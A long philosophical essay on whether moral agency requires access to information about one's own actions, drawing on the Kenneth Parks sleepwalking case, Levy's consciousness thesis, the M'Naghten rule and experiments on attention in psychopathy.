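# Whether moral agency requires the capacity to process information about one's own actions

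## What a moral agent must be able to know about its own actions

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adults are moral agents, while infants, cats and thunderstorms are not, even though they can cause harm. Philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires. Some argue that a moral agent must be able to take in certain facts about its own conduct, such as what it is doing and whom this affects. If they are right, a being could reason well, talk fluently and plan far ahead and still not be a moral agent, because it cannot take in facts of this kind. Such arguments appear in the literature on psychopathy and, more recently, on artificial systems.

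Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent in nearly these words and notes that many related ideas share the name. Haksar uses it for beings whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, and Gary Watson for beings who can act competently in moral matters. A being can fit the first definition without fitting the second. For example, parents expect a ten-year-old to keep a promise long before the child is good at weighing one duty against another.

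Philosophers also disagree about how much the capacity must include, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three readings. On the weakest, an agent need only be able to obey a rule such as the one against stealing, even if only fear of punishment moves it. On the strongest, which comes from Kant, the agent must be able to rise above its feelings and act for the sake of the moral law. On the intermediate reading, altruistic impulses are enough. Semler's definition excludes only the weakest reading, since someone who responds only to the threat of prison is not acting for moral reasons. On either of the other two, a moral agent needs a general ability to recognise moral considerations and act on them across many kinds of situation, which one can call a moral capability.

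### Excuses and exemptions

Someone can have this capability without using it on a given occasion. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, insist that responsibility depends on having the relevant capacities. If it depended on using them properly, nobody could hold responsible weak-willed or wilful wrongdoers, who fail to respond to reasons they were able to respond to. A driver with excellent eyesight can still fail to notice a cyclist, so a single lapse is poor evidence that someone lacks the capability.

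In everyday talk about blame, people make two kinds of plea for someone who has caused an injury, according to Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, which influenced much of the later work on responsibility. Some pleas, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", concern the injury. People who accept them stop resenting the injury but still treat the man as someone who owes others goodwill. Other pleas, such as "He's only a child", concern the man himself. Accepting one of these tends to lead people to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude and think about managing, treating or training him. Strawson thought you could talk to such a person, and even negotiate with him, but not really quarrel with him.

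According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, the now standard names for the two kinds of plea, "excuse" and "exemption", come from Watson. An excuse is a reason not to blame a moral agent for one particular act. An exemption is a reason not to count a being as a moral agent at all, for a time or permanently. Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French version of a 1987 essay, allows that an exemption may also be local, lifting only some demands. This somewhat conflicts with defining an exemption as a reason not to count a being as a moral agent at all.

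Brink and Nelkin go further and deny that excuses and exemptions form separate classes. They propose that an exemption is an excuse that covers unusually many actions or lasts unusually long. Cases vary independently in how many actions they cover, how long they last, and whether the obstacle lies in the agent or in the situation. Kleptomania is in the agent but affects a narrow range of acts. A phobia can be just as narrow and last a lifetime. Dementia from dehydration affects nearly everything a person does but may pass quickly. Poor light is an obstacle in the situation. Brink and Nelkin seem right that there is a continuum, and it helps explain how a claim about information could settle whether something is a moral agent. Not knowing something on one occasion is a very common excuse, while never being able to know it begins to look like an exemption.

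### Control and awareness

Philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible for an act only if they had enough control over it (the control condition) and were aware, or able to be aware, of certain facts about it (the epistemic condition).

One popular account defines control as reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons for and against an act and to adjust one's behaviour accordingly. This need not involve deliberation. *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* (Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, 2021) gives the example of a person who sees a drowning child and automatically jumps into the water. The person is responding to an excellent reason without having to think about it.

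The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the condition with a single case. John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Even if John had all the control that blame requires, he is arguably to blame only if he was aware of four things.

To be blamed for what happens to Mary on a treadmill when he presses a button, a man must be aware of his act. If he took the button for a light switch, or had no idea that Mary was on the treadmill, he seems not to be to blame. Being aware of the act under just any description is not enough. A man who knows only that he is bending his index finger does not know, in the relevant sense, that he is pulling a trigger. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller add that the man must know that he is the one doing it. They borrow an example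 from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which somebody asks a man why he is ringing a bell and he replies that he had no idea he was ringing it. He can hear the bell, but he lacks the first-person thought that he himself is ringing it.

John had to be aware of the moral quality of the act. Some philosophers think this requires believing that the act is wrong. Others think it is enough that he was aware of what makes it wrong, for instance that it would hurt Mary, whether or not he applied the word "wrong" to it. The choice matters because some beings may understand that an act hurts somebody without really understanding wrongness.

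John had to be aware of the consequences, though not in detail. Some philosophers would require him to have foreseen a broken arm or something very similar. Others would require only the thought that someone might get hurt, and many only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Finally, he arguably had to believe that he had a permissible alternative, such as leaving the button alone. This requirement is the most doubtful. Carolina Sartorio argues that a person can be blameworthy even if they know they have no alternative, as long as that knowledge plays no part in their decision.

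The awareness required here can fall short of knowledge. In a case from Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar under that name. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not know that the powder was arsenic, but he believed it was, and he is no less guilty. On many accounts, the agent also need not be thinking of the relevant belief at the time. A babysitter who forgets about an allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, absent some special excuse. Neil Levy offers one account of how much awareness remains without conscious thought. On his view, the agent must be able to retrieve the information easily, and it must already be guiding the agent's behaviour.

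George Sher defends what he calls responsibility without awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list Gunnar Björnsson, Peter Graham and Holly Smith among those who deny that there is a distinct epistemic condition at all. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller treat the epistemic condition as an aspect of control, arguing that nobody can respond to a reason they are unable to detect.

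These points concern single acts, and a claim about what kind of being someone is needs a further step. Ignorance does not always excuse. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, he may be to blame for not knowing what the button did, and therefore for what happened to Mary's arm. The blame then goes back to an earlier moment when he knew, or could have known, what he was risking. A being that can never become aware of the relevant kind of fact has no such earlier moment, so it has an excuse every time, which is all an exemption is on Brink and Nelkin's view.

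The step also holds on many of the competing views about awareness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a "capacitarian" family of views, on which the mere capacity for awareness can be enough for blame. A being that cannot become aware of the facts fails that lower standard too. The step is harder to defend against philosophers who tie blame to the quality of will that an act expresses. If an act can express contempt for others even when the agent is unable to register how it affects them, permanent ignorance would not automatically exempt the agent from blame.

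### What, why and to whom

Information about one's own actions includes at least what one is doing, why one is doing it, and how it affects others. A person can know any of these without knowing the rest. For example, a manager who turns down a job applicant may know that she is rejecting him and that he will be out of work, but be wrong about why she is doing it. She believes she is rejecting him because of his qualifications, when the real reason is his accent.

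Strawson distinguishes knowing what one is doing from having a correct view of one's reasons. He claims only that people often know just what they are doing, and that the reasons they think they have are often their real ones and not rationalizations. Rosen doubts that anyone can confidently identify a fully clear-eyed wrongdoer, because of the opacity of other minds "and even of one's own mind". The standard list of four contents omits the agent's reasons. This seems right in the manager's case, since few people would excuse her for misreading her own motives. If moral agency required explaining one's own actions correctly, there might be very few moral agents. The case for requiring information about the act and its effects on others is much stronger, because people who lack that information are ordinarily excused.

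### Two senses of "conscious"

The claim that an agent must be "aware" of something is ambiguous in another way. Block (1994), in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*, distinguished two ideas that the word "consciousness" covers. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, which means that there is something it is like to be in the state. Pain is the usual example. Access consciousness is the availability of a state's content for reasoning and for guiding action. In Semler's example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and uses this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, although the belief has no particular feel.

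An agent can have information that influences its behavior and still lack access to it. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but they can reliably guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal when an experimenter makes them. The information influences their answers, but they cannot reason from it or act on it of their own accord, so Block does not count it as access conscious. An agent that had information about the harm it does only in this way could not use it in the sense that matters for responsibility. Semler regards access consciousness as plainly necessary for moral agency and argues that phenomenal consciousness is not. The argument about information relies only on the claim about access.

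### The argument and four questions to put to it

In steps, the argument is this.

1. A moral agent must have a general moral capability.
2. No being can have that capability unless it can take in and use information of a certain kind, for example about what it is doing or whom this affects.
3. This agent has an impediment that prevents it from taking in or using that information.
4. So this agent is not a moral agent, whatever else it can do.

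Step 2 is an information-processing condition. Step 3 describes an agent that is blocked from one kind of processing but whose other abilities are largely intact. The conclusion follows from the premises, and the closing words of step 4 make it interesting, because intelligence in other areas does not compensate for the block. Whether the premises are true of a given agent depends on whether the capability requires this information, whether the agent can get the information another way, whether the block is total or partial, and whether it is lasting or temporary.

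Theories of responsibility differ on dependence. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* (2008) describes one camp that treats a general capacity for practical reasoning as sufficient, and another that requires the capacity to grasp specifically moral considerations and to control oneself accordingly. The more a theory includes in the capability, the more kinds of information it will make indispensable. It is easy to make step 2 true by definition, by counting the missing information as part of the capability. A sound defence has to show what the agent becomes morally unable to do without that information.

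Even where the information is indispensable, the argument can fail because the agent may have another way to get it. Block describes LH, a Harvard undergraduate who could not recognise faces, even his mother's, after a car accident. Shown a photograph of a face, LH could pick out a second picture of the same person from a set of five almost as well as anyone else, but he could not tell who it was. His girlfriend began wearing a special ribbon, and he recognised her by it. LH could still wrong her, or keep a promise to her. Morality requires him to know who she is, but he need not find out in the normal way. The ribbon works only when she wears it, and it would mislead him if a stranger put one on. A substitute has to be reliable enough, and quick enough, to make a difference to what the agent does.

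Most real impediments are partial, and reasons-responsiveness comes in degrees. Brink and Nelkin define two extremes. A strongly responsive agent recognises and acts on every sufficient reason, while a weakly responsive one does so in at least one possible situation. The strong version would exempt everyone who ever gave in to temptation, and the weak version would admit a being that responded correctly in a single possible situation, so neither works as the standard for moral agency. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose *Responsibility and Control* (1998) is the best-known theory of this type, choose a standard between the two. They require an understandable pattern in the reasons to which an agent's decision-making responds, and some of those reasons must be moral. This standard is sensible but not very precise. It implies that counting an agent's failures cannot settle whether the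 agent meets it. An agent that misses a tenth of the relevant facts at random might still show the pattern, while one that misses a smaller share might not, if those are exactly the facts that concern other people's suffering.

An exemption can be temporary, since children grow up and delirious patients can recover. In such cases step 4 holds at most for a period. It may not hold even then, because an agent can have a capacity without being able to use it. A French speaker under anaesthetic still knows French. Similarly, if a temporary block leaves the moral capability in place and only stops the agent from using it, then the agent has been a moral agent throughout and has an unusually broad excuse rather than an exemption.

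## A man who killed while sleepwalking

Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, killed his mother-in-law in the early hours of 24 May 1987, apparently while he was asleep. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992), he drove 23 kilometres to the house where she and her husband were sleeping, stabbed her with a kitchen knife and seriously injured her husband. Then he drove to a nearby police station and told the officers that he had just killed two people and that it was all his fault.

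He had no apparent motive. That year he had lost money on horses, stolen some $30,000 from his employer and lost his job, but his parents-in-law knew about this and stood by him. His mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant", and he was due at their house for supper that day to talk about his problems.

Five doctors, including neurologists, psychiatrists and a sleep specialist, testified for the defence. They were sceptical at first, but all concluded that Parks had been sleepwalking. He had always slept very deeply, and several of his relatives walked or talked in their sleep. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy’s Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, adds that two recordings of his sleep showed abnormalities. One doctor testified that Parks would not have appreciated what he was doing, understood its consequences or been able to stop. Another, Frank Ervin, testified that in deep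 sleep the cortex, which controls thinking and voluntary movement, is "effectively in coma", while older and deeper structures can still move the body. He may have overstated how inactive the cortex is, since *Unconscious Motives and Actions* describes a scan of one sleepwalking patient in whom large frontal and parietal areas of the cortex had shut down but another part, the anterior cingulate, was active.

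The prosecution called no experts of its own. A jury acquitted Parks of murder, the trial judge acquitted him of attempted murder, and two higher courts upheld the verdicts. In Canadian law the prosecution must always prove that the accused acted voluntarily, and the evidence was that sleepwalkers do not. Justice La Forest thought sleepwalking would be very difficult to fake, since it would take the right symptoms, the right medical history and a battery of tests. Philosophers who discuss the case mostly assume the diagnosis was correct.

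### Acting without knowing it

The man in Anscombe's example who did not know he was ringing the bell is in a mild version of Parks's position. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe proposed that an act is intentional if a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it, one that asks for the agent's reasons. The bell-ringer rejects the question. He may be leaning on the button, but he has no reason for ringing the bell because he does not know that he is ringing it.

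Anscombe also thought that agents normally know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. Someone who writes on a blackboard with her eyes shut knows what she is writing, although she has to look to find out whether the chalk is leaving a mark. Donald Davidson objected that a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may doubt that he is succeeding, but if he does succeed, he makes them intentionally. So Anscombe's claim probably does not hold for every description of an act. But even Davidson's man knows that he is writing and what he is trying to do.

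The bell-ringer doesn't know at first what he is doing, but he can find out by observation, as a bystander would. He looks round, sees his elbow on the button and moves it. Parks had his eyes open and could hear, but this did not help him find out what he was doing. Anyone else would have understood what was happening from his mother-in-law's pleas.

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci (2017), in *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility*, argue convincingly that Parks was acting that night, unlike a man having an epileptic fit. He took his own car, followed a route he knew, passed at least four sets of traffic lights and used a knife as a knife. His movements had goals, and he adjusted them to his surroundings. If this is right, the courts' description of his conduct as involuntary does not fully explain why he is not to blame. He had a good deal of control over his body but lacked information about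 what he was using it to do.

### Levy's awareness thesis

Neil Levy discusses Parks in his book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). His main claim, which he calls the consciousness thesis, is that people are morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. For a bad act, these are facts that make it bad. The condition concerns the facts as the agent believes them to be, so Dorfman would have met it even if the chemist had sold him sugar.

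Levy offers this only as a necessary condition. He believes that nobody ever deserves blame, because too much of what people do depends on luck. Caruso explains that Levy defends the thesis anyway, partly because he expects more people to accept it and hopes it will reduce unjust blame.

Levy calls information conscious when it is "personally available", meaning that it is easy to retrieve and is "online", or already guiding behaviour. Information is easy to retrieve if a wide range of ordinary cues would bring it to mind without a leading question. This is close to Block's access consciousness, but Block's definition requires the information to reach many different systems in the mind, while Levy leaves it to scientists to find out whether it does.

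He thinks they have found it out, and relies on the global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. *Artificial consciousness* describes the theory as saying that the brain contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete for access to a workspace with limited capacity, and the winner's content goes out to all the others. For example, once the smell of smoke enters the workspace, a person can mention it, connect it with the oven she left on and decide to run downstairs.

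The theory is less settled than Levy suggests when he says that almost all neuroscientists working on the topic accept it. Shepherd and Levy (2020) acknowledge in *Consciousness and Morality* that there are several rival views of consciousness. However, the argument about Parks depends only on the weaker claim that conscious information reaches many parts of the mind and unconscious information reaches few.

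Levy's account starts with the drive. Parks had driven for years, and practice had given him what Levy calls action scripts, chains of movements in which each movement triggers the next, as in changing gear. A script can respond to a bend in the road or a red light, but only if practice has built in a response to that cue. People can do complicated things this way. One patient who had taken the sleeping drug zolpidem later had no memory of getting out of bed, logging on to her email and sending three messages in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks.

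At the house, something may have interrupted the script. Levy suggests that sleepwalkers can become violent when this happens because they register the interruption as a threat. Information about the knife was online, because it was guiding Parks's hand, but he could not retrieve it for reasoning. Information about his mother-in-law's begging was not online. The sound reached his ears, but none of his scripts included a response to it, and on Levy's account it never entered the workspace, so it was never connected with his affection for her, his memory of how she had helped him or his belief that killing is wrong. If he had been awake, he would have understood at once that her begging mattered.

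Levy argues that this clears Parks under both leading theories of responsibility. Some philosophers hold people responsible for acts that express their values and attitudes. The stabbing did not express Parks's attitudes, because the facts about it never reached them. Others require responsiveness to reasons. Levy allows that Parks's scripts may have been weakly responsive, but that falls short of the standard Fischer and Ravizza set. This is a good argument because it identifies something Parks could not do without the missing information, which was to check what he was doing against what he cared about. It does not simply define that information as part of moral agency.

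### Absent-minded drivers, forgotten dogs and Huckleberry Finn

People also do many things automatically while awake. Someone who drives home while thinking about work may remember nothing of the journey, but Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller point out that we would still hold her responsible if she negligently hurt somebody. Levy accepts that the same kind of script may guide both her and Parks. They differ in how they would respond to something unexpected. If a child ran into the road, the driver would stop thinking about work, and everything she knows about children and cars would bear on what she did next. Facts about the traffic and the pedestrians are personally available to her even while she isn't thinking about them.

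Cases of forgetting are harder for Levy's view. In an example from George Sher's essay "Out of Control", a mother called Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. Collecting them has never taken long before, but this time a dispute keeps her there for hours. She forgets the dog, and it is unconscious when she returns. Most people would blame her. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, a reply to Levy, Sher (2008) argues that we are often responsible for acts we do not consciously choose, and that these acts are still, in a sense, within our control. He concedes that "control" is an awkward word for this.

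Shepherd and Levy discuss a similar case from Angela Smith, in which someone forgets a friend's birthday. They argue that there is strong reason to excuse a person who has forgotten a fact, because she cannot weigh it against her values. That seems too lenient for Alessandra. Levy also cannot easily trace her guilt to an earlier decision, since leaving the dog for a few minutes had always been harmless.

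Sher may therefore be right that people can be to blame for what they do unawares, but this does not make Parks responsible. Alessandra's knowledge about the dog was not guiding her behaviour, so it was not personally available in Levy's sense. But she could have remembered the dog at any moment, for example if somebody had mentioned the heat, and she could have seen why this mattered. If moral agency requires only the capacity to become aware of such facts, Alessandra meets that requirement, and Sher's example is no objection to it.

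Nomy Arpaly's objection concerns praise. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise even though he is not conscious, under an appropriate description, of what makes his act right. Her view fits part of ordinary practice. King (2022) notes in *Responsibility and Consciousness* that we often excuse people because they acted unconsciously, but sometimes think spontaneous behaviour reveals more about a person than careful deliberation does.

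Levy would have to say that Huck deserves no direct credit, which is hard to believe. But unlike a sleepwalker, Huck knows that he is hiding Jim, that Jim wants to be free, and what will happen if the men looking for runaways find him. When they ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says he is white and then leads them to think there is smallpox on board, a lie no script could produce. Huck knows what he is doing and whom it affects, and he gets only the moral verdict wrong. So Arpaly's example supports the view that one can act for moral reasons without believing one is doing right, but not the view that one can do so without knowing what one is doing.

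Levy's thesis may also excuse too many people. In an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen, people chose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. They preferred the man whichever he was, and decided that his strength was the one that mattered for the job. Levy excuses them for the sexism of the choice because they were unaware of it. Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, argues that Levy should go further. In one study he cites, people played a financial game more selfishly with a briefcase on the table, and none of them noticed its influence. Caruso reasons that if unnoticed sexism is an excuse, the unnoticed influence of a briefcase should be one too. Levy replies that people in situations like this still know what they are doing and are unaware only of what influenced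 them.

This reply is sensible, but one can also use it against his verdict on the sexist choices. The people who chose the police chief knew that they were rejecting a candidate and, like the manager who misread her own motives, were mistaken only about why. Parks did not know what he was doing, why he was doing it or to whom, so his case cannot show that ignorance of one's motives alone excuses someone.

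Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci accept that Parks is not to blame but think that he is "marginally" responsible, so that those who suffered may legitimately feel some resentment. They point out, correctly, that he is a full moral agent, that he acted, and that his act caused the death. But resentment is usually a response to ill will or indifference, and they agree that he showed neither. Nobody could reproach his father-in-law if he never wanted to see Parks again, but it does not follow that Parks owes him an answer in the way a murderer would.

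### The M'Naghten rule

Lawyers have long used a version of the epistemic condition. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot and killed the British prime minister's private secretary, and a jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. Their answer, the M'Naghten rule, became the standard test of insanity in much of the English-speaking world. Defendants meet it if a disease of the mind impaired their reason so much that they did not know the nature and quality of the act, or did not know that it was wrong.

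The two halves of the rule correspond to awareness of the act and awareness of its moral quality. A woman who strangles her husband under the delusion that he is a python does not know the nature of her act. A man who kills his neighbour because he believes God has ordered it knows he is killing somebody but may not know it is wrong. Some philosophers, including Levy, excuse psychopaths for a related reason.

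Parks clearly did not know the nature of his act, but the courts did not find him insane, because the insanity rule also requires a disease of the mind. An accused person who acts as an automaton because of such a disease is found insane and may be detained. If the automatism has another cause, the accused goes free. Chief Justice Lamer relied on the doctors, who agreed that sleepwalking is not an illness. La Forest also considered public safety. He found it unhelpful to ask, as some judges had, whether the cause lay inside the person, since ordinary stress may affect a sleeper much as a blow to the head affects someone who is awake. He gave some weight to whether the violence was likely to happen again. The sleep specialist, Roger Broughton, knew of no sleepwalker who had been violent more than once.

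A year earlier, English judges had reached the opposite result for a man named Burgess, who fell asleep while watching a video with a friend and hit her over the head with the video recorder. A doctor in that case described sleepwalking as an abnormality of brain function that might recur, and the insanity verdict stood. As far as anyone could tell, Burgess knew no more about what he was doing than Parks did. The verdicts differed because of the medical evidence about the cause and the future danger. The lawyers Grant and Spitz complain in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking* that the Parks judgments failed to clarify where the line between the two verdicts lies. Neither verdict blames the sleepwalker, which agrees with Levy's view.

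### If Parks had never woken up

The insanity rule treats permanent and passing impairments alike, as long as the person had the impairment at the time of the act, but the difference matters a great deal for moral agency. Parks was a moral agent before and after that night, and his excuse covered only what he did during the episode. He faced court proceedings over the money he had stolen from his employer, and nobody suggested that sleepwalking excused the theft.

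Suppose instead that he sleepwalked and became violent every night. He would have the same excuse each time, but he would wake up each morning and could learn what he had done. If he then left his car keys by the door, people could blame him for that. This would be culpable ignorance, and it depends on his having waking hours in which to take precautions.

Suppose that one night he entered this state and never left it. He has already learned to drive, cook and send emails, and he goes on doing these things. He could not have been in this state from birth because, as Shepherd and Levy point out, people seem to need consciousness to acquire scripts. If he runs someone over, he has the same excuse that Parks had, and he will have it again tomorrow. He has no waking hours in which he could have done better. His family would hide the knives and the car keys, and after a while they would stop expecting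 him to apologise. On Brink and Nelkin's view, an excuse this broad and lasting is an exemption.

If an injection could wake him, he would plausibly still have his moral capability, just as a French speaker under anaesthetic still knows French. In that case he would be a moral agent with an extremely broad excuse. If nothing could ever wake him, it is hard to see what having the capability would amount to, since he could never use it.

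More skills would not make him a moral agent either. If, before that night, he had practised freezing whenever anyone shouted "stop" until he did it even in his sleep, people would be safer around him. But he would also freeze when an actor shouted it on television, and he would keep attacking a victim who was too frightened to speak. He would be reacting to a sound, and whether he was hurting someone would still make no difference to what he did.

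## Experiments on what psychopaths fail to notice

Kenneth Parks took in almost nothing about what he was doing, but only for one night. A psychopath robbing a shop is awake and knows that he is robbing it. Since 1980, though, some psychologists have argued that he fails to notice much else, because his attention stays on the money. If they are right, psychopathy persistently blocks one kind of processing in people who otherwise reason well, which is the kind of case the argument about missing information depends on.

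Psychopaths are usually described as charming and manipulative, with shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and remorse, and impulsive, often criminal behaviour. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the idea in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) and suspected that a single subtle defect caused all these traits. Psychologists still disagree about what the defect is. Psychopathy is not in the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. The forensic psychologist Ava Green explains in a 2026 essay that it overlaps with antisocial personality disorder, which the manual defines mainly by behaviour, but that someone can behave badly without the emotional traits or have the traits without a criminal record.

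Researchers mostly measure psychopathy with the psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained assessor interviews a prisoner about his life, checks his answers against his file, and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, such as pathological lying and lack of remorse. The maximum is 40, and the threshold for psychopathy is usually 30 in North America and often 25 in Europe. According to Hamilton's *Examination of the Neurobiological Underpinnings and Cognitive Correlates of Psychopathy* (2018), about 1 per cent of Americans and 20 per cent of prisoners are psychopaths. Such figures depend on the threshold used. Researchers still dispute whether psychopaths are a distinct group or people at the far end of a continuum, according to *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (2026). A high score describes how someone has behaved and how he strikes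 an assessor, but doesn't explain why he is like that.

### Too little fear, or too narrow a focus

The older explanations of psychopathy concern emotion. In 1957 David Lykken sounded a buzzer before giving people electric shocks and measured how much they sweated while they waited. Psychopaths sweated less. Lykken concluded that they are born with less fear than other people, so that punishment teaches them little. James Blair's theory concerns other people's distress. An ordinary child who hits his sister sees her cry, finds this unpleasant, and gradually comes to feel bad about hitting. Blair thinks psychopaths don't form this association because their amygdala, a part of the brain involved in this kind of learning, functions poorly.

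Ethan Gorenstein and Joseph Newman proposed a different explanation in 1980, later called the response modulation hypothesis. Response modulation means briefly suspending what one is doing to take account of something unexpected. Someone running for a train who hears a stranger fall will normally stop at least long enough to see whether she is hurt. On this hypothesis, a psychopath's attention stays on the train, so he never considers whether to stop, even though he may be fully able to feel concern.

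*Impaired Integration in Psychopathy* (Hamilton, Hiatt Racer and Newman, 2015) describes two kinds of evidence for this. First, psychopaths' emotional deficits tend to disappear when the experimenter directs their attention to the emotional material. For example, they are bad at learning to hold back a punished response while they are also working for rewards, but they learn it as well as anyone when avoiding punishment is their main task. Second, psychopaths also overlook things that have no emotional content. In an experiment by Zeier, Maxwell and Newman, people had to respond to a target while a nearby distractor called for the opposite response. When a cue had already drawn their attention to the target's location, the distractor interfered less with psychopaths than with other prisoners, so their narrow focus was an advantage. Without the cue, it interfered with both groups equally.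 Lykken's theory cannot explain this difference, since there was nothing to be afraid of.

### The startle experiment

People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are afraid, so psychologists can measure fear without asking about it. *Attention moderates the fearlessness of psychopathic offenders* (Newman, Curtin and colleagues, 2010) reports using this method with 125 prisoners, who watched coloured letters on a screen and knew that one colour could be followed by an electric shock. When the task was to report the colour, psychopaths showed as much fear as the other prisoners. They showed less fear than the others when the task was about the letter, for example whether it was upper or lower case.

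The next experiment tested whether it matters what a person is already attending to when a threat appears. Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman (2011), in *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, recruited 87 white male prisoners in Wisconsin. On each trial a prisoner saw a red or green box and a letter, either N or n. Either the box or the letter appeared first, the other followed a fifth of a second later, and both then stayed on the screen. He knew that a red box could bring a shock to his fingers and that a green one never would. The researchers had set the shocks to the strongest level he said he could tolerate, and he received 24 of them over 320 trials. On some of the other trials, a loud burst of noise played 1.6 seconds after the first item appeared, and electrodes under his right eye recorded his blink. His fear score was the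 size of his blinks after red boxes minus their size after green ones.

There were four conditions, which differed in what the prisoner had to report and in which item came first.

| First item | Second item | Prisoner reports | Less fear with higher psychopathy scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Letter | Colour of box | No |
| Letter | Box | Colour of box | No |
| Box | Letter | Case of letter | Not overall |
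| Letter | Box | Case of letter | Yes |

Psychopaths showed less fear than other prisoners only in the last condition, where they were already attending to the letter when the box appeared. In the second condition, where only the instruction was different, they saw the same things in the same order and were as afraid as other prisoners. This is strong evidence against the view that psychopaths simply have little fear, because a general lack of fear would have lowered their scores in all four conditions. In the third condition, psychopathy made no overall difference, but it did interact with working memory. The researchers suggest that psychopaths with a good working memory could keep their minds on the letter task even though the box had come first.

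Baskin-Sommers and her colleagues explain the result with an attention bottleneck. They think that once a psychopath's attention has settled on something, an early filter stops him from processing anything irrelevant to it. According to the older hypothesis, psychopaths fail to shift their attention, and the bottleneck is meant to explain why.

The effect was fairly small. The contrast between the last condition and the other three accounted for about 9 per cent of the relevant variation in fear scores. The results also don't clearly show that the psychopaths failed to notice the red box. A blink is a reflex, and in the letter conditions the prisoners only had to report the letter. They may have seen that the box was red without reacting to it, and could then have used the colour in their reasoning. The box also signalled danger only to the prisoner's own fingers. Missing that warning is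 different from failing to notice that one is hurting somebody else, and moral agency depends much more on noticing the harm one does to others.

### One thing at a time

In 2015, Hamilton and colleagues went further and suggested that psychopaths have trouble quickly combining several pieces of information, whether or not any of them is irrelevant to the task. They call this impaired integration. Suppose a man is lying to a friend. He has to keep his story straight while he watches her face and remembers what she did for him last year. If he can process only one of these at a time, he will finish the story before the others affect him. Over the years, he will also form fewer associations between his actions and their consequences. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the problem to weak coordination between distant brain networks, but they acknowledge the lack of direct evidence for this as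 one of their theory's weaknesses.

In *Information Processing Capacity in Psychopathy*, Hamilton and Newman (2016) tested the idea on another 87 white male prisoners, without shocks or anything emotional. The prisoners had to find a target letter among four letters and press a button to show where it was. The letters appeared either all together for a tenth of a second, or two at a time for a tenth of a second each, with a one-second gap between pairs. The researchers then estimated how well a prisoner with a high or low psychopathy score would do.

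Prisoners with high psychopathy scores got 88 per cent right when the letters came in pairs and 78 per cent when they came all at once. Those with low scores got 83 per cent right either way. Both groups responded faster when the letters came in pairs, but the gain was larger for psychopaths, at 243 milliseconds compared with 172. Psychopathy made no significant difference to overall accuracy or speed.

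Hamilton and Newman adjusted these percentages for each prisoner's average accuracy, so a worse result on one kind of trial had to come with a better result on the other. Before the adjustment, psychopathy scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy on either kind. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that the gap between the two kinds of trial is larger in psychopaths. This difference was barely statistically significant for accuracy (p = .04), though it was clearer for speed. Hamilton and Newman acknowledge that the result fits the bottleneck theory as well as their own.

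### How strong the evidence is

Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, combined 94 samples with 7,340 participants and found a correlation of .20 between psychopathy and poor response modulation, equivalent to a difference of .41 standard deviations between groups. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen psychopath would do worse than a randomly chosen non-psychopath about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The deficit appeared on both emotional and neutral tasks, as Newman's hypothesis implies, but its size varied widely with the task, the measure of psychopathy, and the participants' anxiety and race. Smith and Lilienfeld also found signs that studies with negative results had gone unpublished, so the real effect may be smaller. They think the hypothesis is unlikely to explain psychopathy completely,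 because it conflicts with several replicated findings.

The evidence for an emotional deficit is just as mixed. *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* describes criminals who learned to associate certain faces with something unpleasant. Those with the highest psychopathy scores showed the weakest physical signs of fear, and this depended most on the emotional items of the checklist. Such experiments usually give people no competing task, so narrow attention is not an obvious explanation. But in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, psychopaths had larger amygdala responses than the control group, and only the "secondary" psychopaths, a more anxious type, failed to show normal physical signs of fear. In a 2024 study of 64 offenders, *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy*, fearful faces affected the response times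 of psychopaths and other offenders in much the same way.

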